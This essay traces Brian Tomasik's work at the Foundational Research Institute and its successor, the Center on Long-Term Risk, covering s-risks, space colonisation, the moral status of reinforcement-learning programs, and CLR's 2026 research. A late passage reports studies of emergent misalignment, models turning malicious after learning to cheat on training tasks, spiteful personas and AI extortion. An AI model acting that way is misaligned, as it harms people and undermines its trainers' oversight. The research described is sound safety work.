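FRI was small at first. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, it spent nothing in 2013, because volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 in 2014. GBS Switzerland and EACH together spent 72,261 Swiss francs on it in 2015, about 6.5% of the group's total spending and slightly less than they spent on Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising project. FRI then grew quickly. In 2016 EAF's board allocated FRI 438,622 of the 877,918 francs EAF received in unrestricted donations, almost exactly half. Donors gave another 52,394 francs specifically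 for FRI.

### Director, fundraiser and part-time engineer

Tomasik's title varied. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik*, an author profile above a post from February 2015, lists him as the director of FRI, while the post calls him "our researcher". By October 2016 he was using the title Research Lead, at least in a conversation with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. On his résumé he gives his title as "Researcher" and says he helped create, organise and advise the institute and wrote essays and scholarly articles for it.

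The résumé is also the only evidence for two larger claims, that Tomasik raised FRI's entire 2015 budget and that he hired its first full-time employee, whom he does not name. The accounts show how much FRI spent that year but not who raised the money. If he raised all of it, the total was presumably about 72,000 francs, which one person with many contacts among effective altruists could plausibly have raised.

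Tomasik also returned briefly to software in 2015, at FlyHomes, a property start-up. He built a machine-learning model from scratch to predict home values in Seattle, and says its accuracy came within a few percentage points of that of Zillow, the large property website. He also wrote the system that downloaded data from a dozen sources and refreshed the company's database every hour.

### How space colonisation could multiply suffering

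Much of what Tomasik wrote about AI in this period concerns either the suffering that future technology might cause or the moral status of existing software. He first wrote the main essay on the future, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), in December 2011, before FRI was founded, and made major updates in December 2012 and in March and October 2013. He last changed it in 2019, so some of its details may date from after the founding.

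Tomasik doubts that human values will control the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described how competition might replace beings who value fun and relationships with beings that compete better. Preventing this might take a "singleton", a single agent or government powerful enough to control evolution, but an AI in that position might pursue a goal that humans find pointless. Tomasik also doesn't expect a superintelligence to discover moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists, and he points out that many brilliant people know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway.

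Even if people stay in control, he thinks colonising space could multiply suffering in several ways. They might make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, or send capsules of living matter to distant planets (directed panspermia). Both would repeat the early, painful deaths that he thinks dominate nature on Earth. He considers this perhaps the less urgent danger, because making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, while he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most.

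Computers could do the same thing much faster. A civilisation that wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets. If the simulated animals were detailed enough to feel, most would die in pain soon after birth. Military planners might also simulate battles. Game-playing programs already choose moves by playing out many possible continuations. This raises no concern for the pieces, but an accurate simulation of a war might need soldiers who can suffer.

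An advanced AI might run enormous numbers of small learning programs as parts of larger computations. Some might be "suffering subroutines", which resemble the processes behind pain in human brains closely enough to count as suffering, even without a simulated world. Their owners would have reasons to keep using them, including profit and power. Tomasik adds a category for sources of suffering nobody has thought of yet, which he thinks could plausibly be the largest.

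Colonisation could also relieve suffering. David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists might want to leave it alone. He also argues that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds. Total suffering would then probably rise even if the civilisation rescued every animal within reach, unless suffering among those new minds were extremely rare.

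Tomasik puts the probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. He doesn't calculate this figure from anything, and it covers only suffering, not happiness. Someone who gives happiness equal weight could accept the 70% and still favour colonising space.

### If aliens would come anyway

The essay is more precise about one objection, that if humans stay at home, less compassionate aliens may colonise the same region of space. Suppose colonisation guided by human values is worth −0.5 and colonisation by aliens −1. If human values were sure to prevail, humans should colonise the region whenever the probability P that aliens would otherwise do so exceeds one half.

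But human values may lose control on the way, whether to evolutionary pressures or to a rogue AI. Tomasik gives this a probability Q and at first assumes that the result would be as bad as alien colonisation. Colonisation from Earth is then better only if

−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q) > −1 × P

With Q at one half, the left side is −0.75, so P must be greater than 0.75. He thinks it is hard to be that confident about aliens nobody has seen.

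A rogue AI might do more or less harm than ordinary aliens. If its colonisation has value H, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one, the condition becomes

P > (H − 0.5) / (H − 1)

At H = 0, where the rogue AI causes no suffering, P must still exceed one half. At H = −10, it must exceed about 0.95. The worse the AI would be, the more confident one must be that aliens will come, because colonising always carries the risk of a rogue AI, while staying home carries it only if aliens come. The values are illustrative, and Tomasik says other assumptions could reverse the answer. This is a main reason he remains unsure whether colonisation from Earth would be good or bad.

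Despite his forecast, Tomasik does not recommend trying to stop space colonisation. He expects that people who want to develop AI and settle space will probably do so regardless of opposition, and will end up with most of the world's power. He proposes a bargain in which suffering reducers accept expansion and its supporters take more precautions against suffering. He argues that a good chance of getting part of what one wants is better than a tiny chance of getting all of it. The bargain would also help in the roughly 30% of cases in which technology turns out to reduce suffering.

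He supports this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies were never the first to exploit. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers should not be the first to turn on the supporters of colonisation, though they may withdraw cooperation for a while if the other side makes no concessions.

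FRI made this subject central to its work. In September 2016 Gloor and David Althaus published the essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* for the institute, which is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. They objected that discussions of the future usually contrast extinction with utopia, although humanity could survive and still produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

### Programs that learn from reward

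Suffering subroutines are a danger only if programs can suffer. Tomasik (2014) argued in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that some existing programs have a slight claim to moral concern. Reinforcement learning trains software through reward. A program takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time.

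Tomasik argues that present-day reinforcement-learning programs deserve "a very small but nonzero degree" of ethical consideration. He reasons that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many mental operations relevant to wellbeing a mind performs and how complex they are. He adds that these programs carry out simplified versions of some important operations in animal minds, and that those operations matter to how well an agent's life goes.

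The second premise has the most science behind it. Reinforcement learning descends partly from psychology, from Edward Thorndike's observation that animals tend to repeat actions that have good results. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from each state s. After every step it calculates an error:

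δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If things go better than expected, δ is positive and the program raises its estimate. Dopamine neurons in animals behave similarly, firing more at an unexpected reward and less than usual when an expected one doesn't arrive. Tomasik takes this to mean that the brain runs a form of the same algorithm.

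The resemblance shows that programs and animals learn alike in one respect, but not that the programs feel anything, so the argument depends heavily on its first premise. Tomasik is a physicalist, meaning he holds that nothing exists beyond what physics describes. He sees "conscious" as a label people attach to some physical processes, much as they see faces in clouds. In his view, the label fits better the more features a process shares with a human mind.

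He tests this on a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. The robot compares each reading with its usual level, broadcasts the most unusual one to the rest of its program, adjusts its behaviour and keeps a record that it can report. This roughly satisfies global-workspace theory, according to which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely. Most people would still deny that such a simple machine is sentient. Tomasik considers it marginally sentient, but far less sentient than a human, who has many more abilities.

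Tomasik rejects the idea that consciousness switches on at some level of complexity. If it did, at some point in evolution two unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though their brains would have differed little from the child's. This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but a weaker one for the sentience of simple programs, because consciousness could increase gradually among animals and still be exactly zero in everything simpler. He separately argues that, given uncertainty, readers who do believe in a switch should assign at least some probability to its being on in such programs.

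Many people first learned of these ideas from an interview that the news site Vox published on 23 April 2014, around the time Tomasik finished the first draft of the paper. The headline was "This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral", but his position was milder. He thought that a Goomba, a simple enemy in *Super Mario Bros.*, probably had negligible moral significance, and that more complex characters pursuing goals might deserve a little consideration, which could add up over very large numbers of them. In the paper, he wrote that reinforcement-learning programs were not a top ethical priority at the time.

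### Electrons, tables and sea slugs

Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, questioned Tomasik about this view while investigating which kinds of beings the organisation should care about when making grants. *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) records that both were physicalists who thought consciousness depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. Both also expected consciousness to have no sharp boundary. Tomasik held type-A physicalism, the view that once science has explained everything the brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Muehlhauser was close to this position but not certain of it.

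Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagreed about whether anything is completely unconscious. Muehlhauser thought a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to be conscious at all. Tomasik thought everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree. He treats a concept as a cluster of typical examples, with other things nearer to its centre or farther away. Nothing is infinitely far from the centre, so even an electron fits a little, perhaps 0.01% compared with 99% for a human.

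Muehlhauser replied that nobody would tell someone who loves contemporary brutalist buildings in Ukraine to be slightly fond of sea slugs because sea slugs are such buildings "at least a little bit". He thought Tomasik's theory made consciousness an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

Tomasik granted that people don't ordinarily talk this way, but he thought faint resemblances begin to matter for an agent that tries to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a table even slightly, because if it does, enough electrons would be worth more than one real table. He said a single electron would never affect a practical decision, but the roughly 10^80 electrons in the universe might matter together.

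This makes the size of the weights very important. If moral weight followed the percentages above, about ten thousand electrons would count for as much as a person. Tomasik had no numerical estimate of an electron's weight, and his concern seems to fall as systems become simpler. If it falls steeply enough, he and Muehlhauser would agree in practice about almost everything. But the theory doesn't specify how steep the fall should be, so no one can decide from the theory alone whether to worry about electrons.

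Tomasik also had no settled way to weigh programs or insects. For programs, he suggested comparing their length, or the number of steps they take, with what a brain-like general AI would need. For insects, he suggested counting neurons or taking the square root of the count. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a bee would count for about 1/86,000 of a person by neuron count and about 1/300 by the square root.

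Muehlhauser objected that size is the wrong thing to measure. He would not care morally about a program that imitated a person by looking up every response in a gigantic table, even if it took more steps than a brain does. For the same reason, he wanted to know how an insect's brain works before deciding whether to care about insects.

Neither man knew of an experiment that would settle the matter. They thought they might get a little evidence if they both learned many more facts and watched how their intuitions changed. Tomasik disliked the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else, and to some extent wished he could limit his concern to animals such as complex vertebrates. In practice, he followed Bostrom's suggestion to treat moral theories as parties in a parliament, which must compromise so that none of them dictates the result.

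On 20 July 2017 Mike Johnson, who writes on theories of consciousness, turned the dispute into a criticism of the whole institute. His Effective Altruism Forum post, "Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach", argued against the institute's type-A view of consciousness, as Timelines notes. The issue is unusually serious for an organisation whose purpose is to reduce suffering. If whether a program suffers depends partly on where people choose to draw a line, two researchers could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether there is any suffering to reduce.

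Tomasik had accepted much of this in 2014. He wrote that consciousness, like "tableness", is ours to define, and that no single test for it can be trusted, because someone can always build a trivial machine that passes. He proposed applying many tests at once and asking whether a system passes them with algorithms like those in the brain. Researchers can do that without first agreeing on what consciousness is, but they would still have to decide how much to weigh each test.

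## Adviser to the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017 to 2026

Tomasik still used the title Research Lead at FRI in October 2016, and by about 2020 he said he advised it. The change happened sometime between those dates, but neither he nor the institute gives a date or a reason for it where they describe his role.

Tomasik's résumé lists him as a "Researcher" there from 2013 to the present, which seems to contradict the change, but its opening summary says he co-founded FRI and advises it. The job entry covers both FRI and his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, so "present" may refer to the website. Parts of the entry are also old, since it gives the size of his Facebook group as of May 2015. The summary must be later, because it uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which dates from March 2020. An online bibliography lists Tomasik's *Résumé* (2020) with that wording.

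FRI had grown enough by then to manage without him. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation counted the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff there. Max Daniel gave a talk introducing s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017, and Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann published research in the following months. Timelines covers FRI until February 2018 but has no entry about Tomasik after his conversation with Open Philanthropy in October 2016. That fits a gradual handover, but the list is short and may omit work he was doing.

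CLR's advisers "review and contribute to our research and activities on a pro bono basis", as the Center on Long-Term Risk put it on an older team page, which seems to date from 2023 or 2024. It then had twelve advisers, including David Pearce. By late 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed six, two of them for operations, and Tomasik was still one of them. His title is therefore well attested, but how much advising he does is not. (The older page also calls the psychologist Lucius Caviola a co-founder of CLR, which the newer one does not, so Tomasik is not the only founder missing from it.)

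### A name without "suffering" in it

On 6 March 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk announced its new name. It had changed its strategy over the previous year and now wanted to build a community of researchers working on s-risks. It had moved to London, where it hoped to attract and keep staff more easily, and had hired Jesse Clifton as research director.

The staff had come to find the name Foundational Research Institute "confusing and grandiose" for a small group. British law protects the word "institute", and the word suggested that the group mainly wrote academic papers, although it also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on careers. They also dropped the name Effective Altruism Foundation as a public brand, because they had handed over their community-building work in 2018 and people could easily confuse the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British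 organisation.

CLR began with more than 600 ideas for its name and decided to mention "suffering" only in its tagline and mission statement, because it had found that academics associated the word with direct charity or activism. Tomasik had included the word in his website's name in 2008, expecting it to have broad appeal. He was writing for a general audience, while CLR wanted to recruit and persuade researchers.

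The Swiss foundation remained the legal entity until the end of 2021, when CLR's operations moved to an independent charity registered in England and Wales. The foundation ceased operations in 2025, according to CLR.

### CLR in 2026

Tristan Cook, who first came to CLR as a summer research fellow in 2021, is its managing director. Anthony DiGiovanni leads its conceptual research, and Niels Warncke leads its experiments on language models. The organisation has nine staff and six trustees. It asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, about fourteen times what FRI spent in 2014.

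Cook took over after Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Clifton left because he had come to think, as he explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), that people are "clueless" about whether attempts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected total suffering. The three other members of the conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton went to work part-time on animal welfare grants at Polaris Ventures, a funder, though he was not confident that animal welfare work avoided the same problem.

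Cook and Mia Taylor, who succeeded him together, accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that s-risks are so unlikely that it is hard to find interventions that reliably reduce them, but they still thought the work should continue. Taylor left that August, and she and Clifton are now trustees.

The same difficulty affects Tomasik's calculations about space colonisation, but he kept working on the far future and looked for bargains that would benefit several sides.

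One of CLR's two research programmes, on safe Pareto improvements, is a more technical version of that approach. CLR defines these as changes to agents' bargaining strategies that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each loses 10 in a fight if neither gives way. Before bargaining, they agree to replace the fight with a milder penalty, in which each loses 1, and otherwise to bargain exactly as they would have. The agreement changes nothing if one of them would have given way, but if neither would have, they lose 1 each instead of 10.

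They can do this without agreeing on a fair division of the resource, but they have to bargain as if the penalty for fighting were still 10. If the milder penalty leads one system to hold out more often, the other may end up worse off than before.

Baumann proposed an early form of the idea at FRI in February 2018. An AI could adopt a "surrogate goal", something of little importance that it would still make concessions to protect. Anyone trying to extort the AI could then threaten the surrogate goal instead, and carrying out the threat would do much less harm.

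CLR worries that AI systems or their developers will make early commitments that rule out such arrangements. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do about this and published a research agenda in April. It has also begun testing whether language models will make such commitments, though it has very few people to do the work.

The other programme studies model personas, which are bundles of correlated traits in a language model, and tries to prevent malicious ones marked by spite, sadism or a desire to punish. CLR contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated situations. It then led work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour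 during training and remove it afterwards. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows less of it elsewhere. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that this also prevented the misalignment that can follow when models learn to cheat on their training tasks.

CLR has also studied whether models become spiteful if they learn by playing constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what the other loses. In mid-2026 it narrowed the whole programme to malevolent personas.

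### What became of FRI's first questions

In his 2013 and 2014 papers for FRI on suffering subroutines and reinforcement learning, Tomasik asked whether programs could be victims. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies AI mainly as a possible cause of suffering. In most of Tomasik's scenarios, suffering is a by-product of something else, whereas the Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is mainly about AI that creates suffering deliberately.

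The change lets CLR avoid much of the trouble that Mike Johnson saw in FRI's theory of consciousness, because people can object to a spiteful AI with power over them without deciding which programs can feel. It also means that neither programme addresses the risk that Tomasik thought might come from huge numbers of small programs that nobody intended to hurt.

The agenda no longer includes wild animals either. FRI still had a research plan on them in 2016, but by 2018 its parent foundation listed wild-animal research as a separate project.

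CLR's values have changed less. On its *About us* page, CLR still counts the suffering of animals and possible artificial minds, and holds that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering. The word "easily" leaves room for people who hold a weaker view than Tomasik's.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

Tomasik also advises the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Baumann and the Danish writer Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, according to EA Forum (2020). CRS confirms his role on its team page. Baumann is also a trustee of CLR.

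In some ways the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is closer to the early FRI. It publishes books and essays on suffering-focused ethics, and its essay contest on space expansion and suffering takes up the subject of Tomasik's 2011 essay on the future. On its *Essay contest* page, CRS also appeals for $100,000 to hire researchers in AI or space governance and announces a working group on s-risks and AI governance that will start in January 2027.

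Tomasik added a note dated 27 June 2022 to an older essay, *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Tomasik, 2014). In it, he named CRS as his first choice for donors who want to reduce suffering in the long run. He put CLR close behind and said that CRS needed the money more. He disclosed that he advised both.

In 2014, Tomasik also endorsed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that worked on making advanced AI safe, in *My Donations Past and Present*. It is not among the four organisations he now recommends on the home page of Essays on Reducing Suffering, which are CLR, CRS, Animal Ethics and the Humane Slaughter Association. One possible reason is a concern he raises in another essay, that an AI with almost the right values could cause more suffering than one with no interest in living things. If that concern is right, research that brings AI most of the way to human values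 could make things worse.

### Writing and revising since 2017

Tomasik says that most of his work on his websites "these days" is adding to and revising existing articles. He describes most of his new pages as half-baked or niche.

Tomasik published the essay *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* in January 2015 and revised it in December 2017. He proposes that happiness can outweigh a person's pain if the person, while in pain, would agree to keep enduring it in return for future happiness. If they would refuse any such offer, preventing the pain takes priority over everything else. He calls this view consent-based negative utilitarianism.

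Tomasik sees several difficulties with this test. Animals cannot say what they would accept, and one person may want different things at different moments. An opponent could also build a "positive" version that favours happiness. He admits that his preference for the negative version rests on moral intuition.

He also co-wrote *Framework for Integrating Animal Welfare into Life Cycle Sustainability Assessment* with the academics Laura Scherer, Oscar Rueda and Stephan Pfister. The paper, which appeared online in 2017, added animal welfare to a standard method for measuring a product's environmental effects. It compared eight animal foods using three measures, based on the animals' quality of life, how long they live and how many of them a given amount of food affects. Insects came out worst on all three, mainly because it takes so many of them to make a meal, even though one measure allowed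 for differences in cognitive ability. As in the wild-animal essay, the result depends on whether insects can feel.

On 16 August 2018 Tomasik and Pearce were guests on the AI Alignment Podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The host, Lucas Perry, had them discuss metaethics, the question of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true. Tomasik, an anti-realist, had said in a 2016 interview that moral commitments matter because people care about them. If everyone's values eventually converged, he would expect the cause to be one group winning a competition for power, not a discovery of moral truth.

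Dated material from after 2020 is scarcer. Tomasik updated the résumé and short biography on briantomasik.com with CLR's new name, so he must have edited them in March 2020 or later. The most recent interview he lists on the home page of Essays on Reducing Suffering is one with John Lamberton from 2022, so the interviews there don't show what he thinks of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. His essays are also hard to date. The one with the 2022 note about donations still gives its last nontrivial update as May 2018.

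### What others credit him with

In September 2023 Peter Singer told the Australian podcaster Joe Walker that Tomasik, Oscar Horta and the philosopher Catia Faria had helped to develop wild-animal suffering as a subject in animal ethics. Singer had previously thought the subject too speculative to include in *Animal Liberation*, but their work influenced his decision to discuss it in the 2023 revision, *Animal Liberation Now*. Tomasik had written to Singer about insects and rainforests eighteen years earlier.

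Singer knows why he changed his own book and had nothing obvious to gain from explaining it, but he credited three people without saying how much each had influenced him. He had already cited Tomasik and Horta in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), which supports the claim on Tomasik's résumé that Singer has cited his essays.

Philosophers often cite Tomasik to disagree with him. In *The Oxford Handbook of Consequentialism* (2020), Tyler John and Jeff Sebo discuss his case for reducing wild animal populations, which they call the "Logic of the Logger". They argue that present evidence does not support destroying habitat, though they don't rule out that it could sometimes be right. They also consider how such policies might change people's attitudes to animals. Jacy Reese Anthis cites Tomasik's work on consciousness in a 2022 paper defending a similar theory.

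These citations show that scholars treat his essays as a position they have to answer, even though he published most of them on his own website. They are weaker evidence for the claim on his résumé that several academic papers on wild-animal suffering exist "as a result of" his work, since the scholars could also have come to the subject through Ng or Horta.

The EA Forum's entry on Tomasik gives the most generous assessment, crediting him with establishing the field of wild animal welfare "perhaps more than any other individual". Members of the effective altruism movement write and edit these entries, so this is good evidence of his standing among them but weaker evidence of who came first. The entry also calls his 2006 essay the first explicit statement of the argument for earning to give, although Gordon Irlam's came earlier.
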